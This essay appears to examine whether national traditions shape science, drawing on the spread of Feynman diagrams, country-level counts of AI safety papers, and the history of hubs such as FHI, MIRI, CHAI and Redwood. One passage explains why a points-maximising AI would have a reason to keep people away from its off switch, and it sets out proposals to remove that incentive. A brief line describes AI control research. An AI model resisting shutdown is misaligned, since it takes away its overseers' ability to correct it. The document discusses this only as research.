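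The refugees who fled Nazi Germany from 1933 onwards provide only an imperfect test of this explanation. They should have made American theory more German if style comes from training, or become more American themselves if it comes from departments. These effects are hard to separate, partly because American theory was already changing before the refugees arrived. *Quantum mechanics as a stimulus for American theoretical physics* quotes the physicist John Van Vleck, who thought that America "came of age in physics" in the late 1920s, when its young theorists quickly joined the work on quantum mechanics.

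In *The early years*, Serber (1967) describes American theoretical physics as weak and provincial in the late 1920s but comparable to the best within about fifteen years. He gives much of the credit to the school that J. Robert Oppenheimer built at Berkeley. Serber had worked closely with Oppenheimer, so he may overrate Berkeley's contribution, but he and Van Vleck agree that Americans did much of the work of building up the field in the United States.

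Those Americans had learned much of their physics in Europe. Van Vleck, Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi were among the theorists who went abroad after their doctorates and then set up training at home. Rabi said that in Europe they could learn "the music" of research, not just "the libretto". If Schweber's description is right, American theory stayed pragmatic even though its leaders had trained at places like Göttingen and Copenhagen. This suggests that departments, more than training, made American theory pragmatic, but the evidence isn't decisive because these men had grown up and studied in the United States first.

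Hans Bethe's career shows how hard it is to attribute one physicist's style to a national tradition. He left Germany in 1933 and settled at Cornell. In 1947 experimenters measured a tiny, unexpected shift in the energy levels of hydrogen, and Bethe quickly produced a rough calculation of it that left out relativity. Schweber considered this kind of work American. But before moving to the United States, Bethe had spent time in Rome with Enrico Fermi, who also liked quick, simple calculations.

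### Subtracting what other countries share

Nathan Reingold thought that historians had often written too loosely about science in the United States. He set a standard in *The Peculiarities of the Americans* by which pragmatism is an American trait only if it was markedly stronger in the United States than in Western science generally.

Schweber's wartime evidence needs a comparison between countries. British physicists also worked on radar, so military projects can explain an American style only if they affected American theorists more or differently. The claim about shared departments is stronger because it already contrasts American arrangements with European ones. But it still needs some measure of how pragmatic theorists were in each country, and a collection of striking quotations can't provide one.

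Reingold's warning about historians' assumptions also applies to physics. He distinguished histories centred on knowledge, on the doing of science and on its context, and the choice among them can affect whether a historian finds a national difference. In the late 1940s, Tomonaga Sin-itiro in Tokyo and Julian Schwinger at Harvard independently developed very similar versions of quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. Richard Feynman, an American like Schwinger, developed a version at Cornell that looked completely different. A historian who compared only the theories would group Schwinger with Tomonaga and leave Feynman on his own. A historian who studied daily work could reasonably find a national difference, because American theorists had far more students and were surrounded by new particle accelerators.

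### How Feynman's diagrams spread

Feynman's version relied on drawings. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light, and the full calculation has to include exchanges of any number of them. Feynman drew each possibility as a diagram, with a straight line for an electron, a wavy line for a photon, and a corner wherever they met. Each line and corner stood for a piece of mathematics, so physicists could use the drawing to work out which expression to write down. Exchanging one photon requires one simple diagram, and exchanging two requires nine.

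Each extra photon in a diagram multiplies its contribution by about 1/137, and two multiply it by roughly 1/19,000, so physicists could stop after a few diagrams. Before 1948, people who attempted the two-photon calculations got lost in hundreds of terms, many of which came out infinite.

Most physicists couldn't do the calculations at first, even with the diagrams. When Feynman presented the diagrams to 27 fellow theorists at a meeting in Pennsylvania in 1948, he baffled nearly everyone (Kaiser 2005, *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*). Freeman Dyson, a young Englishman who had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger, then proved that their methods and Tomonaga's were equivalent and published step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams.

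The rules weren't enough either. That autumn Dyson joined 11 other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their new building wasn't ready, so they shared one office for much of the term, and Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated the electron's magnetism as 1.001147 in units where the simplest theory gives exactly 1. (Others later found mistakes in their algebra, which changed only the fifth decimal place.)

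The young theorists then took jobs across the country and taught their own students. Kaiser traced the authors who used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. Dyson's Princeton group and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of these articles. All but two of the 114 authors had learned from Dyson, one of his apprentices or Feynman himself. A student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody belonged to this network, was advised to pick another thesis topic or leave graduate school.

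Age also mattered. Over 80% of the authors were graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and older physicists mostly kept the tools they had.

As Feynman diagrams spread, their use changed from one department to the next. Kroll's students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules for turning the drawings into equations. Theorists at Rochester relied less on those rules and drew the diagrams as pictures of particles colliding in the new accelerators. Geoffrey Chew's group in Berkeley rejected the theory behind the diagrams and tried to build a new one from the drawings. Students drew diagrams that looked like their teachers', so a drawing's style can often show where its author trained.

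These differences in research were real and lasting, and they all arose inside the United States. A study of Berkeley alone would therefore have given a very misleading picture of American physics.

Physicists also put Feynman diagrams to many new uses with little regard for how well they fitted the problem. Each extra particle exchange multiplies a contribution by 1/137 for electrons, but by somewhere between 7 and 57 for the forces inside an atomic nucleus, so the nuclear contributions keep growing and the calculation breaks down. Feynman warned Fermi in 1951 not to believe any such nuclear calculation. More than half of the articles with diagrams still applied them to nuclear topics, because the new data were in that field and young theorists knew how to use diagrams.

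### Differences between countries

Kaiser, Ito and Hall, in *Spreading the tools of theory*, extended the history to Japan and the Soviet Union. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman's method. In these models, physicists catch an idea, go through an incubation period while they learn it, and pass it on. To count the physicists who had adopted the method, they went page by page through one leading journal in each country, because authors often cited Feynman without using his method or used it without citing him.

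Japanese physicists adopted Feynman diagrams particularly quickly. They had already developed similar methods, and new postwar institutions helped them share what they learned from abroad. Soviet physicists began using the diagrams later, and adoption was slower, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to the Cold War and to resistance within Soviet institutions. Soviet use increased in the mid-1950s, when American and Soviet physicists began to meet at workshops again.

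A few Soviet theorists did learn the diagrams from publications alone. They became competent at one way of calculating but didn't pick up the looser, improvised uses common among people who had learned in person.

The comparison is limited because the journals only roughly represent national communities, and Bettencourt and colleagues counted a few British authors in the American community. Still, it is among the better evidence that countries matter, and it provides specific reasons. Governments restricted travel, and Japanese physicists built institutions that circulated information. Both affected how soon people could learn a technique and from whom.

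### Which causes could affect alignment

The career incentives that Harwood described could affect alignment research wherever universities do the hiring. Someone who wants an academic post has to convince a department of computer science, mathematics or philosophy, much as German geneticists had to impress zoologists, and so has a reason to choose problems the department already respects. Departments' preferences could vary between countries. Companies and small non-profits don't hire this way, so the effect should be strongest in countries where most alignment researchers are academics. It would take many years to appear.

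The effect Schweber describes could appear much faster, because a researcher gets new colleagues on the first day of a new job. Alignment researchers at an AI company work alongside the people who train its models and can find out what those people need. A theorist in a mathematics department hears different questions from colleagues. But this would mostly produce differences between employers rather than countries, since a company with offices in London and San Francisco can organise both in the same way.

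Training is the most plausible way for a research tradition to shape a small agenda. Dyson's group at Princeton was about as large as the whole workforce of some alignment agendas, and within six years it had changed how American theorists calculated. One good supervisor could similarly change how a field of ten researchers works. Unlike the physicists of 1949, alignment researchers can download and run each other's code. Experimental methods may therefore spread between countries more easily than ways of choosing definitions or judging whether a theorem is worth proving, which people still learn largely through personal contact. The resulting schools needn't be national, as the differences between Columbia, Rochester and Berkeley show.

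Patronage can change a field within months, but one donor's choices become a national tradition only if their effects last after the grants end, for instance through permanent posts. American geneticists' ties to agriculture lasted because the field continued to depend on private money.

Although alignment is only about twenty years old, the slow influence of schools and universities could still affect it. Most alignment researchers learned another subject first, often in institutions much older than the field. If they are like the physicists who kept using the tools they learned when young, they will bring that subject's methods with them. National differences in mathematics or computer science could then enter alignment before any country has its own alignment school. These differences should weaken as more researchers train in alignment from the start.

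## Publication counts and how countries' AI research differs

If habits from mathematics or computer science carry over into alignment, and those habits vary by country, some of the variation should show up in what each country publishes about AI. Counting papers has a big advantage over the histories of physics and genetics because it applies the same rules to every country in the same years, which is what Winchester wanted from a comparison of geneticists. But large countries publish more of nearly everything, so raw totals are weak evidence of what their researchers prefer to study.

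### The specialisation index

The usual correction is the specialisation index, which economists also use for exports and call revealed comparative advantage. For one country and one topic, the formula is

$$\text{index} = \frac{x / C}{T / W}$$

Here x is the number of papers the country published on the topic, and C is the number it published on all AI topics. T and W are the corresponding counts for the whole world. The numerator is therefore the topic's share of the country's AI papers, and the denominator is its share of the world's.

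Suppose 40 of a country's 1,000 AI papers are about robots, while robots take up 2% of AI papers worldwide. The country's share is 4%, so its index is 2. An index above 1 means the country specialises in the topic.

The formula is equivalent to (x/T)/(C/W), the country's share of the topic's papers divided by its share of all AI papers. A small country can therefore have a high index in a topic where it publishes only a few papers, and the United States can have an index below 1 in a topic where it publishes more than any other country.

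The index is unreliable for very small topics. Suppose researchers worldwide have published 20 papers on an alignment agenda, and a country produces 5% of all AI papers. One paper on that agenda would give the country an index of 1. If one doctoral student there writes three, the index is 3, and it drops to zero in the next period if the student leaves.

### Working it through for AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning classifier to identify AI safety articles in a large collection of research. For 2019 to 2024, it found 11,829 articles from the United States, 6,772 from China and 2,588 from Germany. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

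Those counts are the values of x. They make up 21%, 12% and 5% of the world's safety articles, so the world total, T, is roughly 56,000. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, puts safety at about 2% of all AI research, so T/W is about 0.02. The table of safety articles doesn't include C, each country's total output of AI articles, but dividing x by 0.02 gives the value of C at which the index would be 1.

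| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world's safety articles | Total AI articles at which the index would be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | about 591,000 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | about 339,000 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | about 129,000 |

A country specialises in safety if its actual number of AI articles is below the number in the last column. For instance, if the United States had published 450,000 AI articles, its index would be (11,829/450,000)/0.02, or about 1.3. With 700,000 articles, it would be about 0.8.

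Comparing two countries' indexes doesn't require the world totals, because they cancel out. The American index divided by the Chinese one equals the ratio of their safety papers (11,829/6,772, or 1.75) multiplied by China's total AI output and divided by America's. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, China passed the United States in its share of AI papers in 2018. If China's total AI output in ETO's collection was at least as large as America's, safety's share of American AI research was at least 1.75 times its share of Chinese AI research. ETO also found that Chinese organisations were less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall, which implies an index below 1 for China.

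The size of the gap depends heavily on the data release. The earlier analysis found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and attributed 30% of them, or roughly 13,500, to American organisations. The newer figures drop 2018 and add 2024. Americans published 66% more in 2024 than in 2019, so their count should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. The underlying data or the classification probably changed. A fall in the American share from 30% to 21% would by itself cut the American index by almost a third.

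ETO also defines safety very broadly, to include security and related concerns, and warns that its classifier produces some false positives. The German car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles, so many of the articles may be about the safety of vehicles and machinery. The Technical University of Munich took part in 340 of Germany's 2,588 articles, or about 13%. If Germany turned out to specialise in safety, we would want to check how much of that came from this one university before attributing it to a national tradition.

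### What six countries specialise in

Siyi Zhou, Tianxing Pan and Qing Ke calculated the index across all of AI. They collected papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals, removed workshop papers and those with missing information, and were left with 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021. A statistical model sorted the words in titles and abstracts into 150 topics. Because a paper can cover several topics, the model divided each paper among them in proportion. The researchers then labelled the topics by hand. They report similar results with 100 or 200 topics.

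Six countries produced 60% of the papers, and their specialities differed.

| Country | Main specialities, 1990–2021 |
|---|---|
| United States | A diverse set, especially language processing and robotics |
| China | Computer vision, and classical statistical methods such as clustering |
| United Kingdom | A few topics in language processing and classic algorithms |
| Japan | Robotics and manufacturing |
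| Germany | Language processing |
| France | Mathematical topics |

France's result best fits the idea that national traditions shape research, since it matches the reputation of French mathematics. But "mathematical" is a loose label here. Zhou, Pan and Ke describe one large group of topics as maths-related models, and it includes graph neural networks and genetic algorithms (search methods loosely based on evolution). Researchers can publish a lot on such methods without proving a theorem. So the French result doesn't show that French researchers would favour alignment agendas built on proofs, though it makes that guess a bit more reasonable.

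Japan may specialise in robotics because its large robotics industry hires researchers and pays for their work, rather than because of a national research tradition. Germany and the United States both specialise in language processing, although historians usually present their scientific traditions as opposites.

China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, but the American advantage in language processing appeared only in the 2010s. An old American research tradition can hardly explain that advantage on its own, so something newer must have contributed, such as the growth of companies with enough text and computing power to train language models.

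### How related topics lead to new ones

To test for path dependence, the same study first measured how closely topics are related, based on whether the same people write about them. Each topic gets a list of numbers recording how much each author has published on it. The relatedness of two topics is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the topics have no authors in common.

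Suppose there are only three authors. The first has written four papers on topic A, the second has written three on A and three on B, and the third has written four on B. The paper counts by author are (4, 3, 0) for A and (0, 3, 4) for B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 9. Each set of counts, treated as a vector, has length 5, so the relatedness is 9/(5 × 5), or 0.36. That is slightly higher than the median for real pairs of topics, 0.31.

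The study then split the papers into three periods: the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010 to 2021. For every topic in which a country did not yet specialise, it checked whether the country specialised in that topic in the next period. Countries were more likely to do so if they already specialised in a closely related topic.

They also calculated each topic's "density", the proportion of its total relatedness that comes from topics in which the country already specialises. If a topic has three neighbours with relatedness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the country specialises only in the first, the density is 0.6. Density was much higher for topics that countries went on to specialise in than for topics they didn't.

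Part of this pattern may come from how the study measured relatedness. It used a single fixed map of topics, based on papers from all three periods. If many Chinese researchers moved from topic A to topic B in the 2010s, their papers would make A and B look more related and would also give China its new speciality in B. A stricter test would measure relatedness using only earlier papers, or only papers from other countries.

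Still, some path dependence seems likely, because people find it easier to move to a topic where they can use what they know. The study also found a possible reward for doing so, since papers close to their country's existing strengths were more likely to be among the 5% most cited of their year. At a closeness score of about 0.6, the chance was four times as high as at 0.1, and the relationship remained after controls for team size, year, field, and collaboration with companies or foreign researchers.

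The full model explained little of the variation in which papers became highly cited, and adding closeness raised its pseudo R², a measure of fit, from 0.031 to 0.046. Even so, a modest citation advantage could influence which students get jobs and so sustain a national speciality, much as the job market did in Harwood's account of German genetics.

If alignment works the same way, countries would likely start with the agendas closest to the research they already do. French researchers might start with formal guarantees and Japanese researchers with the safety of robots. The study can't test this because it doesn't separate alignment from other AI research. Its data also end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and a lot of alignment research is now about language models that didn't exist then.

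### Language models and bias

A more recent study, *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, covers language-model papers from 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. It used a small language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers for relevance, then grouped the 16,193 relevant papers into 50 topics by the similarity of their abstracts.

American, Chinese and British researchers share core problems, including how to adapt models efficiently, improve their reasoning and reduce hallucination. American researchers also published a lot on applications and prompting, and Chinese researchers on models that combine images with text. The top British topic was using language models to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

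China's interest in images continues its strength in computer vision from the 2000s, which looks like path dependence again. Because this pattern persisted through a complete change in the technology, it is some of the better evidence for a lasting national difference in AI research. We can't tell from it whether the cause was training, or employers and government customers who wanted computer vision in both periods.

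About two-thirds of the papers are from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison covers a short period when researchers were reacting to the same few models. Of the shared topics, hallucination is the closest to alignment, and only some alignment researchers would count it as alignment work.

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) looked for national differences in research on AI bias, a field closer to safety. They sorted 692 papers into five areas, such as health and language models, and found that the mix of areas differed across 11 countries. Differences as large as the real ones almost never appeared in 10,000 random reshufflings. But the association between country and research area was weak to moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

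China accounted for about 19% of contributions on language models and on recommender systems, but only 1.5% of those on general methods for fairness, where the United States accounted for 55%. This could reflect different ideas about fairness, or simply which countries have engineers working on language models and online shops. Paper counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the differences came from very small groups. In research on bias in graph-based methods, the University of Virginia had 75% of the first-author papers from the leading institutions. A table of countries would show this as an American speciality, although it is mainly the work of one university.

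### The sudden reversal in responsible AI

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The United States' count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812.

This report and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) use the same four general AI conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and the same two on fairness and ethics (FAccT and AIES). Both give a total of 1,278 papers for 2024, but their figures for individual countries that year differ, so the way papers are counted by country may have changed.

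| | 2024, as published in 2025 | 2024, as published in 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All countries | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The American figure for 2024 rose by 18% between editions and the Chinese figure by 20%, though the total included no new papers. Stanford HAI must have changed how it assigned papers to countries or found affiliations it had missed before. The appendix to the 2026 report explains how the team selected papers, using keywords and then checks by people and a language model, but not how it assigned them to countries. The revision is too small to cause the reversal by itself, since the United States leads in both versions of the 2024 data, but it shows that the country figures can change by a fifth for reasons unrelated to research.

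The American figure for 2025 is also exactly half the revised figure for 2024, which may be a coincidence but is worth checking before anyone relies on the number.

Other evidence supports the direction of the change. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all accepted papers at NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, and found that China had become the largest contributor. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authorships from China and 9,058 from the United States.

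The size of the change is harder to believe. China had a third more authorships than the United States at NeurIPS, but more than twice as many responsible-AI papers across the six conferences. ETO's figures imply that Chinese safety research grew about 36% a year from 2019 to 2024, whereas Stanford HAI's count for China grew 152% in one year. It would also be strange for American output to halve while the total rose 19%.

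The two sources appear to conflict, but their categories, safety and responsible AI, overlap only partly. ETO's data suggest that Americans specialised in safety more than the Chinese did up to 2024, while Stanford HAI's suggest that by 2025 the Chinese specialised in responsible AI more than the Americans did. Stanford HAI's keywords include "fraud detection" and "differential privacy" but not "alignment", and security and safety made up 641 of its 1,521 papers in 2025.

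Even if the true swing was half as large, education or culture couldn't have caused it. Most people who presented papers in 2025 had started their training years earlier, and neither country's schools changed much in between. Possible causes that act faster include more submissions from Chinese universities, different incentives to publish at these conferences, and better records of where authors work.

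Someone who had seen only the 2024 figures could easily have written an essay on why American values lead to responsible AI, but would have had to reverse its argument a year later. Duhem made a similar reversal when he attributed the subtle mind first to the English and later to the French. Defenders of national traditions can fairly reply that traditions affect how people work more than how many papers they publish, but if so, total counts can't be evidence for traditions either.

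Politics could soon change the publication counts again. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions. Such a rule would lower China's count even if researchers there kept working on the same topics.

### Who writes papers together

Counting by country works less well for papers with authors from more than one country. In Zhou, Pan and Ke's data, these made up nearly half of AI papers in 2020. They divided credit for each paper among its countries. ETO counts each paper in full for every country involved, so joint work makes countries' profiles look more similar.

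Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China has been American researchers' most common foreign partner in AI safety since 2017, when it overtook the United Kingdom. China's lead probably reflects its large number of AI researchers and, if the paper's data resemble ETO's, a broad definition of safety. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

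The pattern is different in research on bias. Shrestha and colleagues counted 29 papers that the United States produced jointly with the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. The numbers are small, but they suggest that American researchers in neighbouring fields choose partners differently, perhaps because they know different people.

In AI as a whole, the number of joint US–Chinese papers has risen steadily. They have become a larger share of American papers, but their share of Chinese papers has fallen slightly since 2017 because China's total output grew so quickly. ETO also found that the number of joint papers was still growing, but more slowly than before, by only about 3% in its comparison.

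In *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers and found that papers with coauthors from both countries tend to have more impact. This doesn't prove that collaboration improves the work, because strong researchers may find it easier to get foreign partners.

Co-authorship matters to national traditions mainly because it puts researchers in contact. If American and Chinese safety researchers regularly write papers together, methods can pass between the countries, as Feynman's diagrams passed between departments, and differences in method should shrink. But a list of co-authors doesn't show who chose the problem or whether the American author grew up and studied in China.

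### What the counts leave out

That last gap matters most, because all these datasets assign people to the country where they work. KrASIA reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China. A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works at Stanford counts as American. People who move are the most informative cases for testing the effect of training, but the counts put them in the wrong group.

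The language of publication is another problem. ETO includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, and the large AI conferences publish in English. Researchers who want an international audience are more likely to appear in these counts, and they may also be more likely to choose internationally popular topics. If so, the counts would make countries look more alike than they are. A distinct research tradition published in Chinese or Japanese would be easiest to find in the articles left out.

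Broad definitions create the opposite danger, because differences in other kinds of research can be mistaken for differences in alignment research. If ten people worked on the tiling agenda and each had written ten papers, they would account for fewer than one in 500 of ETO's safety articles. Even if they all lived in one city, their country's safety index would barely change.

Publication counts miss some of the most influential alignment research because researchers often publish it on the Alignment Forum or as reports on company websites, which bibliographic databases cover poorly. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes IBM in third place, with 241, and Bosch in eighth, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

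## The record of organisations, money and people in the founding hubs

Publication counts cover some organisations badly, but founding dates, grants and staff lists provide other evidence about them. These records show where the main agendas began and whether they spread between hubs through funding or through people moving.

### Oxford and Berkeley

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one interest among several until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The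 chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

Agent foundations began outside universities. Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's timeline, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute changed direction. From 2013 to 2018 it focused on the mathematical foundations of alignment.

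Researchers in Oxford and Berkeley were in contact from early on. FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote many of his early essays there. The forum LessWrong grew out of the blog. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

FHI and MIRI both worked on how to stop an AI system from resisting being switched off. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. If it is designed only to maximise points, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. In a 2010 report for FHI, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving the system the points it would lose, here 10, whenever someone uses the switch, so that it gains nothing by resisting. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers examined the idea in a joint paper in 2015. They pointed out that such a system also has no reason to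 keep the switch working, or to build one into any new system it creates.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016. Its main agenda was value learning, in which a machine starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value an action at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average. The robot therefore prefers to let her keep the ability to switch it off. The advantage of waiting depends on the owner judging well, and it disappears once the robot is certain what she wants.

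MIRI and CHAI worked on the same problem in the same city, but MIRI's approach was closer to Oxford's than to CHAI's. MIRI's researchers started from an idealised agent with fixed goals. Russell's approach to alignment at CHAI continued the work he had done since the 1990s on inferring goals from behaviour.

### Research on trained models

OpenAI, in San Francisco, and DeepMind, in London, could test ideas on neural networks they had trained themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and several colleagues published a way to teach a system a goal that is hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that this network scores highly. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot could do a backflip. AI companies still use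 versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

More agendas followed in the Bay Area over the next five years.

| Agenda | Began in the Bay Area | First organisations there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2000s | MIRI |
| Value learning | 2016, as an alignment agenda | CHAI |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | OpenAI, jointly with DeepMind in London |
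| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| AI control | 2021–2023 | Redwood Research |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 2022 | Alignment Research Center, then METR |

Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against them and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. The agenda has little in common with agent foundations, though Redwood, which works on control, and MIRI, which developed agent foundations, are both in Berkeley.

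### Checking the genealogy of 323 events

The genealogy of AI safety records events such as new organisations, papers and grants. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of those events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

The share of events in foundations and strategy fell from 67% to 6% mainly because other events became much more numerous. The early period has nine events, so 67% is six of them. The late period has 82 events, excluding grants and other payments, and 6% of 82 is about five. The author therefore found nearly as many events in foundations and strategy in two and a half recent years as in the first nine years.

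Some of the founding dates disagree with other records.

| Organisation | Genealogy | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | 2005 (Sandberg) |
| MIRI | 2005 | 2000 (MIRI) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2013 | 2012 (Sandberg) |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2015 | 2016 (Sandberg) |

The genealogy's author dated MIRI from its turn towards AI risk, but by MIRI's account that turn was complete by 2003. Either way, the event predates the genealogy's first year. Leaving the event out would change the early share from six in nine (67%) to five in eight (63%). The dates for the other two institutes are each off by a year, which doesn't move them into another period.

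The sources for recent events are a bigger problem. The author took the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from Arb Research's review, which covers only technical work, so a philosophical paper from 2025 was less likely to be included. The author took the list of new organisations from a survey of the field's growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Because the genealogy draws on both sources, its agreement with either is weak confirmation.

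*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists eight full-time workers at the active organisations it classifies under agent foundations and 122 at those under interpretability, including 40 at Anthropic, which also does other safety work. A researcher at CHAI commented that the list gave the centre 10 technical staff when it had about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing, but errors of that size couldn't close a gap of 15 to one.

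### What a fixed local culture can't explain

The Bay Area was a hub when agent foundations was the best-known agenda there, and it remained one when most of the new work was on language models. A constant local culture can't by itself explain this shift. The obvious candidate explanation is progress in AI, since there were no large language models to study in 2005.

Local culture could still have affected the speed of the change. People in a region full of software engineers may have been quicker to start running experiments once neural networks became good enough. If so, the Bay Area should have turned to experiments earlier than Britain did.

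National research traditions did not shape the pursuit of learning from human feedback. Half of that work came from London. One month after the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and several colleagues published experiments in which a person watched a system play Atari games and blocked disastrous moves. A second program then learned to do the blocking, and it worked well when the disasters were simple but less well when they were complicated. FHI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, a very different setting from Californian engineering culture.

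MIRI also fits the cultural explanation poorly, because it never became a mainly experimental organisation despite the practical culture around it. It had been in the Bay Area for over a decade before it first tried engineering-heavy research alongside its mathematics in 2017. Its leaders were reacting to trends in AI, and by 2020 they had become pessimistic about all their existing research.

Mechanistic interpretability and AI control fit the explanation better, because both started in the Bay Area and spread to London later. But so few people were involved at first that the region's influence is hard to separate from that of Olah or Redwood's founders.

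### Did the agendas follow the money?

National research traditions partly shaped which agendas the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) pursued in its first years. Sandberg writes that the institute sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. Outside academics on its appointment panels also limited some of its hiring, much as professors of zoology and botany limited German geneticists.

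FHI turned to AI before large AI donors funded it. From 2005 to 2016, the institute got 60% of its money from an Oxford school endowed by the businessman James Martin, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. These grants helped FHI grow to about 40 staff, but they can't have caused Bostrom's interest in AI.

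In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, so a large part of the second grant went unspent. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape such restrictions, and FHI closed in April 2024. The local institution clearly mattered here, but it affected whether people could work at Oxford more than which problems they chose.

Donors also influenced where organisations were based. MIRI began in Georgia, and GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, began in New York. Both moved to the Bay Area, reportedly to be closer to their funders. But MIRI had turned to alignment before it moved in 2005, so its agenda can't be a product of Californian culture.

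Later grants didn't keep that agenda going. MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, but its leaders had lost confidence in their research two years earlier. Slow progress seems to have mattered more to them than their budget.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable fund had announced about $160 million for its causes, and the genealogy records $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the collapse. Redwood received $6.6 million of that in July. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and set out its control agenda in 2023. The genealogy's count of safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and the new interest in AI could have hidden a real loss, so the rise isn't strong evidence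 that the field could do without FTX's money.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for proposals in technical AI safety that ranked 21 research areas, including interpretability. The public ranking allows a fairly clean test of whether funders lead researchers or follow them. If funders lead, researchers who depend on grants should move into the favoured areas after the announcement more than staff at AI companies, who don't need the money. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups. If funders follow, the favoured areas should already have been growing. The genealogy's count of interpretability papers did rise from 69 in 2021 to 257 in 2024, though earlier grants could have caused some of that growth.

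Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, thinks funders did lead. Transformer reports that he called the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The roughly $1 million in recorded interpretability grants is very little to set off a surge. However, the genealogy puts $326 million under "field-building", which includes training programmes. A donor that pays for these can influence which mentors new researchers meet, and none of that money would appear as an interpretability grant. Open Philanthropy also funds some of the research on this question, including Arb Research's review, and is Transformer's main funder.

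### Government money

Governments have become large funders since 2023. They account for about $339 million of the $764 million in grants that the genealogy lists, or 44%. Some of these figures are announced budgets that governments may not have spent yet. Britain accounts for $233 million, including $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on formal guarantees.

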